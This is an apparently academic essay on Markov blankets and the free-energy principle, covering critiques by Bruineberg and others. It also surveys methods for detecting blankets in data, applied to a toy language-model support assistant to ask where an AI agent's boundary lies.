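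In a causal graph, a variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its children are the variables its arrows point to. Its Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Anyone who knows the values of all of these can learn nothing more about the variable from the rest of the graph.

Five variables are enough for an example. Four come from the support assistant: the prompt $C$, the tool called $D$, the tool run $X$ and the outcome $U$. The fifth, $G$, is 1 if a fault makes the gateway run the wrong tool on this ticket, which happens 25% of the time. The graph is

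$$C \to D \to X \to U, \qquad G \to X.$$

The blanket of $D$ contains its parent $C$, its child $X$ and the child's other parent $G$. Only $U$ lies outside.

Suppose the model is equally likely to call either tool on some prompt. If we learn only that the assistant solved the ticket, the probability that the model called tool 1 rises to 70%. If we learn that the gateway ran tool 1, the probability is 75% whether or not the assistant solved the ticket. $G$ has no effect on the model, but it still belongs in the blanket. If the gateway ran tool 1 because of a fault, the model must have called tool 0.

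A variable can have many Markov blankets, because adding any outside variable to a blanket produces another one. Pearl calls a blanket that contains nothing superfluous a Markov boundary, as Clark notes in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*.

Every variable in every such graph has a blanket, including variables nobody would call agents. The blanket of $U$, the outcome of a ticket, is just $X$. The definition also doesn't determine which variables to put inside a blanket, so the analyst has to propose a candidate set before calculating its blanket. The blanket of $D$ alone is $C$, $X$ and $G$, while the blanket of $D$ and $X$ together is $C$, $G$ and $U$.

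### Friston's version

The free-energy principle is Friston's proposal that things which persist behave as if they were inferring the state of their surroundings. It began as an account of the brain, and Friston later extended it to living things.

Friston's 2013 paper "Life as we know it" simulates a "primordial soup" of particles in a viscous fluid. "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets", by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, reproduces the result from his code and explains the method. The particles affect one another only at short range, and a third of them exert no electrochemical force on the rest. Once the soup appeared to have settled, Friston drew a graph with an arrow wherever one particle affected another electrochemically. He took the eight most densely connected nodes as the inside and used Pearl's rule to find their blanket. On a plot of the soup, the blanket particles form a shell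 around the inner ones, like a cell membrane.

Friston divides the variables of such a system into four sets. Internal states ($\mu$) are inside the blanket and external states ($\eta$) are outside. The blanket consists of sensory states ($s$), which external states can affect directly, and active states ($a$), which internal states can affect directly. The boundary measures proposed by alignment researchers start from a similar division into perceptions and actions.

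A recent restatement, *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022), writes the division as four equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot\eta &= f_\eta(\eta, s, a) + \omega_\eta, & \dot s &= f_s(\eta, s, a) + \omega_s,\\
\dot a &= f_a(s, a, \mu) + \omega_a, & \dot\mu &= f_\mu(s, a, \mu) + \omega_\mu.
\end{aligned}$$

A dot marks a rate of change, each $f$ is the regular part of the motion, and each $\omega$ is a random fluctuation. Internal states don't appear in the equations for external and sensory states, and external states don't appear in the equations for active and internal states. The literature's term for this pattern is sparse coupling.

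Earlier versions of the argument also assume a steady state. The individual variables keep moving, but the probability of finding the system in any given configuration no longer changes. The blanket condition then concerns those probabilities:

$$p(\eta, \mu \mid s, a) = p(\eta \mid s, a)\, p(\mu \mid s, a).$$

Anyone who knows the sensory and active states at some moment can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside, or about the inside from the outside.

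Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) extends the idea to things of any kind. As Bruineberg's group explains, "sensory" no longer needs its everyday meaning in this later work. One variable can count as an observation of another, just as a physicist might say an electron "observes" a proton.

### From a blanket to inference

A small example shows the step from independence to inference. Suppose half of the support assistant's customers speak French and half speak English. A customer writes the ticket in their own language 90% of the time. The scaffold records the ticket's language in the stored note but gets it wrong 20% of the time. The customer's language is the external state, the ticket's language is the sensory state and the note is the internal state. We leave out active states to keep the example short.

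Given the ticket's language, the note and the customer's language are independent. If the ticket is in French, the note is most likely "French", and the customer speaks French with probability 0.9. If the ticket is in English, the note is most likely "English", and the customer speaks French with probability 0.1. Each value of the note therefore pairs with one set of probabilities for the customer's language. Friston proposes treating these probabilities as a belief that the internal state encodes, so the note "French" encodes 90% confidence that the customer speaks French.

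The pairing works only if different blanket states have different most likely internal states, meaning the map between them is injective. For example, if some customers write in German and the note can record only "English" or "other", French and German tickets produce the same note. Those tickets suggest different things about the customer, so there is no single belief for the note to encode.

Free energy combines two quantities. Writing $q_\mu(\eta)$ for the belief paired with internal state $\mu$, it is

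$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q_\mu(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid s, a)\big] - \log_2 p(s, a, \mu).$$

The first term measures how far the belief departs from the probabilities that the blanket supports. The second term grows as the combination of blanket and internal states becomes less probable. After a French ticket, the note "French" has a free energy of 0 + 1.32 = 1.32 bits, while the less probable note "English" has 2.54 + 3.32 = 5.86 bits.

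Friston and colleagues prove the general result for paths, which are the trajectories of states over time. Given the blanket's path, the most probable internal path also minimises free energy. Their proof is short because they define the belief so that the first term is zero on that path, which leaves only the improbability. The result shows that one can describe what the inside most probably does as inference, but it doesn't add a prediction about what the inside will do.

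Active states can be treated similarly if the random fluctuations in the thing's own states are negligible. Its actions then look as if they keep its sensory states close to those it typically has, while also gathering information about the outside. In this literature, the typical sensory states are called "preferred", which can mislead. If 90% of the assistant's customers complained, complaints would be among its preferred inputs. In Kenton and colleagues' test, by contrast, a goal is something that a decision rule would change to achieve.

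Friston's group makes only an "as if" claim, on the grounds that nobody outside can observe states hidden behind a blanket. That reason doesn't apply to software, where an engineer can read the note. The note contains one word and no probability. The 90% figure comes from the analyst's knowledge of the customers, and the assistant might never use the note.

### A blanket, a boundary and an agent

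Three claims are easy to conflate but need separate support: that a system has a Markov blanket, that the blanket is the system's physical boundary, and that there is an agent inside it.

A blanket in Pearl's sense needs only a graph to exist. Friston's version also requires that all influence between inside and outside pass through the sensory and active states, and that the independence condition hold.

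A blanket marks a physical boundary only if the variables that mediate between inside and outside also lie between them in space. They do in the primordial soup simulation because the forces act at short range, so Bruineberg and colleagues don't find the membrane-like shell surprising. They also ask why the graph includes electrochemical influences but leaves out the Newtonian forces from the same simulation.

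In software, a Markov blanket need not coincide with a physical boundary. A company may run its language model in one data centre and its memory store in another. A blanket around the two could consist of network messages and the settings of a search program, with no surface that encloses them. For an AI system, the comparable claim would be that the blanket coincides with a boundary in the code, such as the one between model and scaffold, and an analyst would have to show this too.

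The claim that there is an agent inside the blanket needs the most support. On Perrier and Bennett's minimal definition, an agent is distinct from its environment, can act and pursues goals. A blanket with active states might meet the first two conditions. It meets the third only if behaving as if minimising free energy counts as pursuing goals. Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues come close to accepting this in a 2018 paper that Bruineberg's group quotes. They suggest that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary agent that optimises the evidence for its own existence.

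The adaptation test gives a reason to resist, because the gateway did not pass it even though the tool it runs, $X$, has a blanket made up of $D$, $G$ and $U$.

### The charge of confusing map and territory

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the free-energy literature uses the term "Markov blanket" for two different things. A Pearl blanket, in their terms, is a property of the graph that a scientist draws, while a Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary that separates an organism from the world. Treating a feature of a model as a feature of the thing modeled is the fallacy of reification.

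The critics support the charge with quotations. In a 2018 paper, Allen and Friston write that one can describe a system's boundary as a Markov blanket. On the next page, they write that the blanket is the boundary and that the system's existence depends on conserving it. In a 2019 paper, Ramstead and colleagues write that Markov blankets result from a system's dynamics, but later they speak of placing one around *Homo sapiens*. The critics argue that if researchers can place blankets wherever they like, then blankets are useful for studying systems but don't reveal where systems end.

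Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. A command from the brain can also make these neurons fire, which lets the patient move the leg on purpose. If we treat the command as the internal state, its child is the firing, and the firing's other parent is the hammer, so Pearl's rule puts the doctor's hammer in the patient's blanket. If we treat the firing as the internal state instead, its child is the movement of the leg, and the blanket still includes something outside the patient, namely anyone else who might kick the leg.

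The gateway fault in the blanket of $D$ raises the same problem. The fault occurs in a different program, and the model neither detects nor causes it. The fault is in the blanket only because it helps determine which tool runs.

Where a blanket lies also depends on how finely the scientist describes the system. The hammer hits a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spinal neurons. With each link that the scientist adds to the graph, a different variable becomes the nearest cause of the neurons' firing and joins the blanket. Scientists usually prefer the graph that accounts for their data most simply, so the blanket depends on the data as well. For example, a brain scan that averages over many neurons cannot support a graph of single neurons or a blanket around one.

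Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that defenders can either keep Pearl's concept, which is sound but doesn't settle any philosophical question about boundaries, or add assumptions about what real systems are like, in which case their conclusions about boundaries depend mostly on those assumptions.

This objection seems right against anyone who claims that the mathematics alone locates agents, but it is less damaging to a modest use of blankets. As with causal models, two analysts who choose the same variables can check each other's results, so an analyst who can defend their choice of variables can still learn something from a blanket.

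### Replies that accept many boundaries

The paper drew 35 published commentaries. One accepts that Markov blankets don't provide a single principled boundary but argues that this isn't a fault, because nobody should expect a general theory of agents to provide one. It adds that relying on extra assumptions isn't arbitrary and is no reason to think that blankets are merely convenient fictions. Another argues that blankets have different interpretations because the models behind them differ, and asks what a model must be like for its blanket to be a boundary in space.

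Clark had already defended a similar view against the philosopher Jakob Hohwy. Hohwy used the blanket to argue that the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends, for the most part, where motor commands reach the spinal cord. He held that the mind can only infer everything beyond, including the rest of the body. Clark replied that a living thing has blankets at many levels, from the parts of a cell upwards, and that no blanket or set of blankets is privileged in itself. He argued that which one we emphasise depends on what we want to explain.

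Blankets also change over time. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes have different bodies, diets and ways of moving, so no single blanket lasts through the animal's life. Clark thinks people's boundaries can change too. If someone comes to rely on a notebook or a pair of spectacles, their boundary may, for some purposes, include that object until they lose it.

Hohwy objects that this multiplies agents. If one boundary includes the notebook and another leaves it out, there seem to be two overlapping agents centred on one organism. Clark answers that we should identify the agent with the continuing process that builds and rebuilds its boundaries, rather than with any fixed boundary.

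Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019), in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, also use Markov blankets to argue against Hohwy. By their criteria, the mind's boundary is nested, exists at several scales and sometimes includes objects in the environment.

These replies may describe organisms correctly, but they imply that blankets alone cannot identify the agent in a composite system. Suppose one blanket encloses the language model and a larger one encloses the model with its memory store. On Clark's view, an evaluator might rightly use the smaller blanket and a court the larger, because they want to explain different things. Which blanket bounds the agent would then have a definite answer only for a given purpose.

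Clark's account of change over time also raises the question of whether an AI agent survives when a company replaces its language model but keeps its memory store and tools. This changes the system about as much as metamorphosis changes a caterpillar. We can't determine whether the same agent has survived by comparing the blankets before and after. We would need to know what counts as the continuing process, and Clark's biological examples rely on a life cycle that the software lacks.

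### Gaps in the mathematics

Other critics doubt that Friston's blankets are as widespread as he claims. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, challenged technical assumptions in the derivation. According to Bruineberg's group, researchers then began to treat Friston's blanket as a separate concept from Pearl's, and later work defined it through sparse coupling.

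But sparse coupling doesn't guarantee independence at a given moment. Suppose each customer always speaks the same language, and the note now records the language of the customer's previous ticket without error. Information about the customer still reaches the note only through tickets, and the probabilities are the same at every ticket, as a steady state requires. If the current ticket is in French, the customer speaks French with probability 0.9. If the note also records French, the probability rises to 0.99, and if the note records English, it falls to 0.5. The current ticket doesn't make the note and the customer independent, because the note holds information from an earlier ticket. Any component with memory can cause this problem, and memory is a standard part of composite AI systems.

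In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley examine linear systems, in which each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables. They argue that few systems meet the principle's conditions, and that its usual version, which assigns probabilities to states, reveals little about the behavior of many physical systems.

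Part of their critique concerns the phrase "flow of the mode", where the mode is the most probable state. The phrase is ambiguous because the most probable state can move differently from the system itself. For example, the assistant's note copies the language of the previous ticket, so when a French ticket follows an English one, the note still records English. The most probable note, given the current ticket, switches to French at once. Even if we describe the most probable note as inferring the customer's language, that description need not fit the assistant's actual note.

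In their reply to the critics, *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) discuss how the ambiguity arose in earlier papers but contend that the critics misinterpret free energy and its relation to improbability, particularly where each reaches its minimum. In another reply, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) finds the critics' derivations largely correct on two points. He agrees that the version based on states is unsuitable for certain simple systems, but conjectures that a version based on paths would restore the principle's power to explain a broad range of physical systems.

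He also co-authored the 2022 restatement, which develops such a version. It assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, so the blanket condition requires internal and external paths to be independent given the blanket's path. This handles the note that copies the previous ticket, because if we know the customer's entire sequence of tickets, we learn nothing more about the customer from the note.

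The restatement doesn't assume a steady state, but it does require the rules of motion to stay the same over the period in question. The random fluctuations must also be smooth, normally distributed and independent of the system's state. These conditions suit a particle in a fluid better than a program that calls one tool and then another.

Pairing internal states with beliefs still requires an injective map, now between paths. Friston and colleagues cite an exact condition for linear systems. For other systems, they point out that many maps between spaces of paths are injective, which makes injectivity plausible in general but doesn't establish it for any particular system. The belief also belongs to the whole path, which in the assistant is the sequence of all the values the note has had. The scaffold overwrites each value with the next, so the current note need not encode the belief.

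One could instead accept an approximate blanket, which allows a little dependence between inside and outside, as measured by conditional mutual information. In the example with the previous ticket, someone who knows the current ticket has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the customer's language, and also knowing the note removes 0.211 of them. Someone has to choose a threshold to decide whether 0.211 bits is little enough, and Bruineberg and colleagues describe the thresholds in some later work as arbitrary. An algorithm that searches for blankets in data needs a similar threshold, because estimates of dependence are almost never exactly zero.

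### The rock objection

A rock seems to have a Markov blanket too. Its surface separates its core from the air, and the core's temperature varies with the surface's. If a blanket and an interior that varies with conditions outside are enough for inference, then the rock's core is inferring the temperature of the air. Bruineberg's group mentions a similar worked example, in which an engine with a centrifugal governor (a spinning device that regulates the engine's speed) meets the formal description of perception and action. If so many things qualify, describing a system this way doesn't help to pick out the agents.

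In a passage of his 2013 paper that Clark quotes, Friston denies that a candle flame can have a Markov blanket, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of molecular interactions almost at once. This argument excludes the flame only when it is described in terms of its molecules. A description of its height and brightness might have a more lasting structure. The argument also doesn't apply to a rock, which is more durable than most organisms.

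The 2022 restatement answers the objection by grading. It calls a thing with an inside and a blanket a "particle", and distinguishes several kinds:

| Kind | Condition | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | It has no active states | Nobody could observe whether it infers anything |
| Active | It has active states | Inference could show in its effects on the outside |
| Conservative | It is active, and its own states have negligible random fluctuations | It looks as if it seeks typical sensations and information |
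| Strange | It is conservative, and its actions reach its inside only indirectly | It looks as if it infers its own actions |

Friston and colleagues argue that this avoids panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere, because claims about inference can apply only to active particles. They suggest that sentient agents may be rightly described as strange particles.

Whether the grading excludes a rock depends partly on how many layers we choose to model it with. Suppose we model an outer layer, an inner layer and a core, with heat flowing only between neighbours. The outer layer exchanges heat with the air and the inner layer, so it fits the equation for sensory states. The inner layer exchanges heat with the outer layer and the core, so it fits the equation for active states. If the injective map also exists, the rock is an active particle. It is probably also a conservative one, since Friston's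 group notes that random fluctuations arguably average out in all large objects. If we instead model the surface as a single layer, that layer exchanges heat with both the air and the core, so it is neither sensory nor active, and the rock is not an active particle.

The strange grade does exclude the rock. The inside of a strange particle must respond to its sensory states without directly affecting them, but heat flows both ways between neighbouring layers of the rock. A thermostat is harder to exclude. If it stores the temperature from its thermometer and uses the stored value to switch a heater, the heater affects the stored value only through the room and the thermometer, as a strange particle requires. By Kenton and colleagues' test, however, a thermostat on its own is not an agent.

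López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, reject the idea that free-energy descriptions can pick out agents. They point out that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have steady-state descriptions. A flame, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but what counts as success for each has a different origin. A cell produces and repairs the structures that keep it going, whereas a thermostat's purpose comes from its designer or user.

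Their proposal, published in June 2026, therefore begins with how a system maintains itself. The system must be autonomous, meaning it regenerates the structures it depends on, and goal-directed, meaning it tends to keep itself viable. Agency begins when the system also adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of possible futures. The proposal introduces Markov blankets only afterwards, as modelling tools. It uses nested and overlapping blankets for the organism's component processes, which run on different timescales, instead of one blanket around the whole organism.

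In the support assistant, the program that builds the prompt reads the stored note, and another program sometimes overwrites it. Blankets around these two programs would overlap at the note, but the overlap wouldn't determine whether they are one agent or two. On López-Díaz and Gershenson's account, an analyst would first have to find out whether the programs keep each other in existence. They don't, because engineers write and repair both.

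## Searching for Markov blankets in a language-model system

We know the support assistant's causal graph, so we can find the Markov blanket of any set of its variables in a few seconds. Deciding which of these blankets, if any, surrounds an agent is much harder, and some ordinary features of software add to the difficulty.

### The support assistant's blankets

The graph's arrows are $T \to C$, $R \to C$, $C \to D$, $C \to L$, $D \to X$ and $X \to U$. The blanket of a set contains its members' parents, children and children's other parents, except any nodes already in the set. We can start with the model's two outputs, the tool call and the language of the reply, and add one part of the system at a time.

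| Inside | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Model's outputs ($D$, $L$) | $C$, $X$ | $T$, $R$, $U$ |
| The same, with the prompt ($C$) | $T$, $R$, $X$ | $U$ |
| The same, with the note ($R$) | $T$, $X$ | $U$ |
| The same, with the tool that runs ($X$) | $T$, $U$ | Nothing |

One could defend each row as the agent. The last row's blanket contains every other variable, which leaves nothing for the inside to be independent of. That row may still look the most natural, because a ticket comes in and a solved ticket goes out.

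Seven variables have 2⁷ − 2 = 126 subsets that contain at least one variable but not all of them, and each subset has a blanket. Even the ticket $T$ and its outcome $U$ have one, consisting of $R$, $C$ and $X$. The criterion therefore needs another rule to choose among the subsets.

If we require that something remain outside the blanket, 64 of the subsets qualify. If we also require that arrows connect the variables inside, 25 remain. The second rule seems reasonable but excludes the model's outputs, because $D$ and $L$ are linked only through the prompt. In a real model, the call and the reply may be parts of one text in which later words depend on earlier ones. If an analyst drew that dependence as an arrow, the model's outputs would qualify again.

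### Nested interfaces and a model without memory

A language model usually runs inside several layers of software. The scaffold around it runs as a process, which exchanges messages and files with other processes. Engineers may put that process in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and network connection, and customers may reach the container through a web service. Each layer communicates through a defined interface, so apart from leaks, the traffic across that interface forms a Markov blanket. If a layer has memory, the blanket is the whole sequence of messages.

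Engineers design the model call, the process, the container and the service so that each depends little on the internal workings of the others. A search for places where dependence drops sharply would therefore find a boundary around each of them, so sharpness is a poor reason to prefer one boundary over another.

Living things also have nested blankets, but *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) attributes an organism's rudimentary "self" to both its blanket and the continuous activity that preserves its goals. A container has a blanket but no such activity, since the operating system and the engineers keep the blanket in place.

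The model also keeps no state between calls. Its weights are constant, and a constant is statistically independent of everything, so a search through data cannot place the weights inside or outside any boundary. Anything that lasts between calls is in the text that the scaffold stores and resends, or in hidden reasoning that some providers keep between requests. In the support assistant, only the note lasts. If we know the current note, earlier tickets don't help us predict later ones, so this single bit is the blanket between the assistant's past and its future.

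The Markov blankets in this system pose a problem for anyone who requires an agent to persist. The model call has a clear boundary, but nothing inside it both changes and lasts. The store does last, but it doesn't select tools. We could require an agent to include both, but that requirement would come from our idea of an agent, not from the blankets.

### Copied text

Scaffolds often copy text. Suppose the support assistant saves each prompt, word for word, in a log. In the graph, the blanket of the model's outputs is still $C$ and $X$, because the model reads the prompt but not the log. But in the data, the logged copy predicts the model's outputs exactly as well as the prompt does. The copy and $X$ therefore form another blanket, and we can't remove anything from it either.

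A blanket with no superfluous variables is unique if the probabilities have the intersection property, a result that *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) credits to Pearl. Roughly, the property means that if $A$ adds nothing to a prediction once we know $B$, and $B$ adds nothing once we know $A$, then neither helps at all. Exact copies, such as the prompt and the log, violate this property because each is informative by itself but adds nothing once we know the other. *Confounding Equivalence in Causal Inference* (2012) proves that the smallest separating set is unique when we find it from the arrows of a graph, so the ambiguity arises when an analyst has data but no graph.

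Several variables can also together carry the same information as one, as *Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* (2020) points out. If the scaffold builds the prompt $C$ by a fixed rule, the ticket $T$ and the note $R$ together determine it. The model's outputs then have two minimal blankets, $\{C, X\}$ and $\{T, R, X\}$, the second of which we found earlier by putting the prompt inside. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the prompt is part of the boundary or inside it.

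The number of blankets grows quickly when variables are copied. In a typical coding agent, a tool's result appears in the tool's output, in memory and in the next prompt. If a blanket has three members and each exists in three identical copies, choosing one copy of each gives 3³ = 27 equally small versions of the blanket.

*Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) gives a test for uniqueness that finds the variables belonging to every smallest blanket. The blanket is unique only if these variables form a blanket by themselves. The paper also proves that adding a little noise to every variable outside one chosen blanket makes that blanket the unique one. This result can't settle the choice between the prompt and the log, because adding noise to either one makes the other the unique blanket. An experiment can distinguish them, because editing the log while the system runs leaves the model's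 outputs unchanged, whereas editing the prompt can change them.

### Testing for independence

The most direct way to find a blanket in data is to test many pairs of variables for conditional independence. The input is a table with one row per run and one column per variable, and the output is a blanket for a chosen variable. *Learning general conditional independence structures via the neighbourhood lattice* (2022) sets out one such procedure, the Grow-Shrink algorithm of Margaritis and Thrun:

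1. Start with an empty blanket.
2. Add every variable that still depends on the target given the current blanket, and repeat until there are none left to add.
3. Go through the blanket and remove each variable that is independent of the target given the rest.

The procedure fails when the target is the tool call $D$ and the assistant's owner has retrained the model. The retrained model calls tool 1 on every ticket, so $D$ never varies and the procedure returns an empty blanket, although the blanket in the graph consists of $C$ and $X$. The procedure assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. A model that always chooses the same best action can violate this assumption.

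Suppose instead that the model calls different tools for different prompts. All six other variables are then related to $D$, at least indirectly, so the growing phase adds them all. The shrinking phase removes $T$, $R$ and $L$ because the prompt accounts for their relation to the call, and it removes $U$ because $X$ accounts for its relation to the call. This leaves $C$ and $X$, which is the correct blanket.

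For the first removal, the analyst compares $T$ with $D$ while holding the other five variables fixed. If each of the five has two values, there are 32 combinations, and 300 tickets give about nine per combination. But a real prompt is a long text that may never occur twice, which would leave no tickets to compare. The analyst can summarise prompts by a few features, but if the summary leaves out something the model used, the ticket will still seem to affect the call directly and will stay in the blanket. Replaying the same prompt many times avoids this but requires access to the running system.

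A conditional independence test can wrongly add a variable to the blanket by finding a false dependence, or leave out a variable that belongs there by missing a real one. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) calls correct test decisions arguably the most fragile assumption of the approach and notes that tests lose power as they condition on more variables.

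The number of tests is manageable. According to *A Recursive Markov Boundary-Based Approach to Causal Structure Learning* (2020), one test per pair of variables can find every variable's blanket under faithfulness, so the support assistant needs 21 tests. But each test has to condition on all the remaining variables. A system with 100 logged variables would need 4,950 tests, each conditioning on 98 variables. With a 5% false-positive rate, these tests could produce almost 250 false links.

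The survey by Averin and colleagues covers independent samples, but successive passes of a loop are not independent, because the assistant's note usually stays the same from one pass to the next. For estimating how often the note records French, 300 successive passes give only about as much information as 33 independent ones. An analyst should therefore use the number of separate runs as the sample size, rather than the number of passes.

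Hidden variables cause further errors. If the model's reasoning affects both the call and the reply but the provider hides it, $D$ and $L$ remain related even after we fix the prompt. The blanket of $D$ in the logs then includes the language of the reply. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) allows for hidden variables and reduces computation by dividing the problem. The method looks for a group of variables that separates two other groups, analyses each side together with the separator, and merges the results. In the support assistant, the call $D$ separates $\{T, R, C, L\}$ from $\{X, U\}$. On synthetic data, this approach substantially sped up several existing algorithms. It does not provide a rule for choosing the agent's blanket from the resulting causal structure.

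### Causal blankets

Memory inside a system can violate the steady-state condition used in the free-energy literature. In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem by examining what information each side's past provides about the other side's future. Their method doesn't require a steady state or assume that the future depends only on the present state.

The method takes a record of two interacting halves of a system over time and a reliable statistical model of how they behave. Suppose one half is the support assistant and the other is a customer whose next ticket depends only on the language of the last reply and on the customer's own past. The method groups all histories of the assistant that give the same forecast of the customer's next ticket, so histories ending in a French reply form one group and those ending in an English reply form another. These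 groups form the active part of the blanket. Grouping the customer's histories by what they predict about the assistant gives the sensory part.

The method outputs this pair of groupings. Rosas and colleagues prove that every split of a system into two halves has exactly one causal blanket, apart from relabelling. Copies of a variable within one half no longer create alternative blankets, because the method compares histories instead of choosing between stored variables.

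Copies of the assistant's state in the outside are still a problem. Suppose the log records the assistant's complete state at every step, and we count the log as part of the outside. The outside's past then contains everything in the assistant's past, so knowing the assistant's past can't improve a forecast of the outside's future. The active part of the blanket is therefore empty, even though the assistant still affects its customers. Rosas's group warns that for partly observed systems, "causal" means only that one thing helps to predict another.

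The analyst also has to supply the split, and there are 63 ways to divide seven variables into two groups. To rank them, Rosas and colleagues suggest measuring what the blanket fails to explain:

$$I(A_{t+1}; B_{t+1} \mid A_{\le t}, B_{\le t}),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two halves. If knowing both pasts still leaves their next values related, a description in terms of perception and action fits the system poorly.

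This measure depends on the time step. For example, we can split the system into the assistant's note and the language of its reply. The leftover information is zero, meaning the split is perfect, when we record every step, but it rises to 0.09 bits when we record every second step, because of the note at the skipped step.

Rosas's group worked through a discrete-time version of Friston's four equations, and the method returned the sensory and active variables that the equations define. The group did not run the method on data, which would be harder because there are so many possible histories. If each reply is in one of two languages, the last ten replies alone have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and a full history of prompts and calls would have vastly more.

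### Blankets whose members change

Text moving through a scaffold, such as a customer's complaint, can start outside the system, enter the prompt and end up in the memory store. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that allows parts to move between the outside and inside of a system in this way.

They accept that a blanket alone doesn't pick out an object, and add the rule that the best division is the one that gives the simplest account of how the whole system behaves.

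The input is a series of measurements on many elements, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse. The analyst also sets how many objects the algorithm may use and how much detail describes each one. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It represents the environment, the boundary and the inside by a few summary variables each. The environment and the inside can't affect each other directly.
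2. It labels every element, at every moment, as environment, boundary or inside. An element's measurements depend only on the summary that matches its label, and an element can't move between environment and inside without passing through the boundary.
3. It re-estimates the labels from the summaries and the summaries from the labels, and then updates the rules by which both change. It repeats this many times.
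4. It starts again at least ten times and keeps the run with the best score, which rewards accuracy and penalises complexity.

The output is a label for each element at each moment and a set of rules for how the object interacts with its surroundings.

Beck and Ramstead tested the new algorithm on four simulated systems. The first was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass a swing from one end to the other. An older algorithm with fixed labels always picked an object centred on the middle ball. The new one most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. Its second most common labelling made the still balls the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. Both labellings match ways people see the toy, but they identify different objects.

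On a burning fuse, the labels followed the flame as it moved through fresh material, though some runs labelled the burnt part behind the flame as the object, with a lower score. In the Lorenz system, a point moves chaotically between two regions. The algorithm labelled one region "object", the other "environment" and the passage between them "boundary", so the labels mark phases of one thing's movement rather than separate things.

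The last test was a cloud of particles that organised itself into something like a cell. The algorithm was allowed up to 11 objects and used five: an early disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels. The same membrane received two labels as it developed, so anyone who counted agents this way could count one agent twice if its behaviour changed.

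Beck and Ramstead judge these results largely by whether they match human intuition. That is a fair check for flames and balls, but people's intuitions differ about where the agent is in a composite AI system. They also say this version is unreliable for prediction, partly because it assumes linear rules. To apply it to a scaffold, an analyst would first have to turn text into numbers, and the method used could change which division is simplest.

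*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) adds requirements for what an object must do, rather than relying on simplicity alone. Its algorithm penalises a boundary for failing these requirements as well as for fitting the data badly. When the data are weak, the requirements mostly decide the result. This makes sense for designing a cup, but in a search for agents, the algorithm could identify different agents from the same logs if the requirements changed.

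### Neural networks and language-model agents

No published study seems to have searched for causal blankets or moving Markov blankets in a running language-model agent. *From Passive Mirrors to Active Agents* (Thomas, Hashash and Saad, 2026) proposes Markov blankets as the boundaries of networked robots, drones and vehicles, but it does so as part of a design for such systems and does not detect the boundaries in an existing one.

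The closest work on neural networks is *Beliefs in feedback*, by Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from simulated agents. Each agent was a simple random machine with a memory, and each one's output was the other's next input. The researchers calculated what an ideal observer would believe about each agent's hidden state. They could recover these beliefs almost perfectly from the network's activations, where beliefs about different agents lay along separate directions.

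They then replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief from a different history. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied, although this did not work for every type of agent. The result shows that a network can track interacting agents separately, but not that the network itself contains agents. The researchers also knew the correct division beforehand.

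Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process in two variables, whatever produced it, could have come from two agents in a feedback loop. As with blankets, a division always exists, so finding one is not by itself evidence of separate agents. They therefore ask when a division is worth making, and one case is when separate beliefs take fewer numbers to store than a joint belief. For a chain of five agents, separate beliefs take 40 dimensions, while a general joint belief takes 59,048. The trained networks used about as many dimensions as the separate beliefs would need.

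This advantage can disappear when an observer records less. In another experiment, hiding one agent's outputs raised the number of dimensions an ideal observer needs from 8 to about 22. The number of components needed to capture most of the variation in the trained networks' activations rose from 16 to 27 on average. An analyst whose logs leave out one component of the system may therefore fail to separate two parts that could be distinguished with fuller logs.

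Researchers studying a real language-model agent would need more than ordinary logs. They should use a model whose reasoning and activations they can inspect, and record the text on both sides of every interface. They would have to restore saved states and run the same prompt many times independently. They should also edit each copy of a text separately and sometimes replace the model's tool call at random. These edits would make the copies differ and change variables that would otherwise stay constant.

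Such a study would also need a control in which a script replaces the model. A script that reads the prompt and calls a tool has the same place in the graph as the model, so it has the same Markov blanket. If the search gave the same result for both, it would have found the boundary of a component without showing that the component is an agent.

Researchers should choose their selection rule before seeing the data. For the support assistant, we could start with the 25 connected sets that leave something outside their blankets. The adaptation test labelled $D$ as the decision when the owner retrained the model, and requiring $D$ to be inside leaves 11 sets. If the agent must also include what lasts between tickets, $R$ has to be inside, which leaves four. Excluding the ticket, because the customer wrote it, leaves $\{R, C, D\}$ and $\{R, C, D, L\}$, which differ only in whether they include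 the language of the reply. None of the last three requirements comes from the theory of Markov blankets, and someone with a different view of memory would get different sets.

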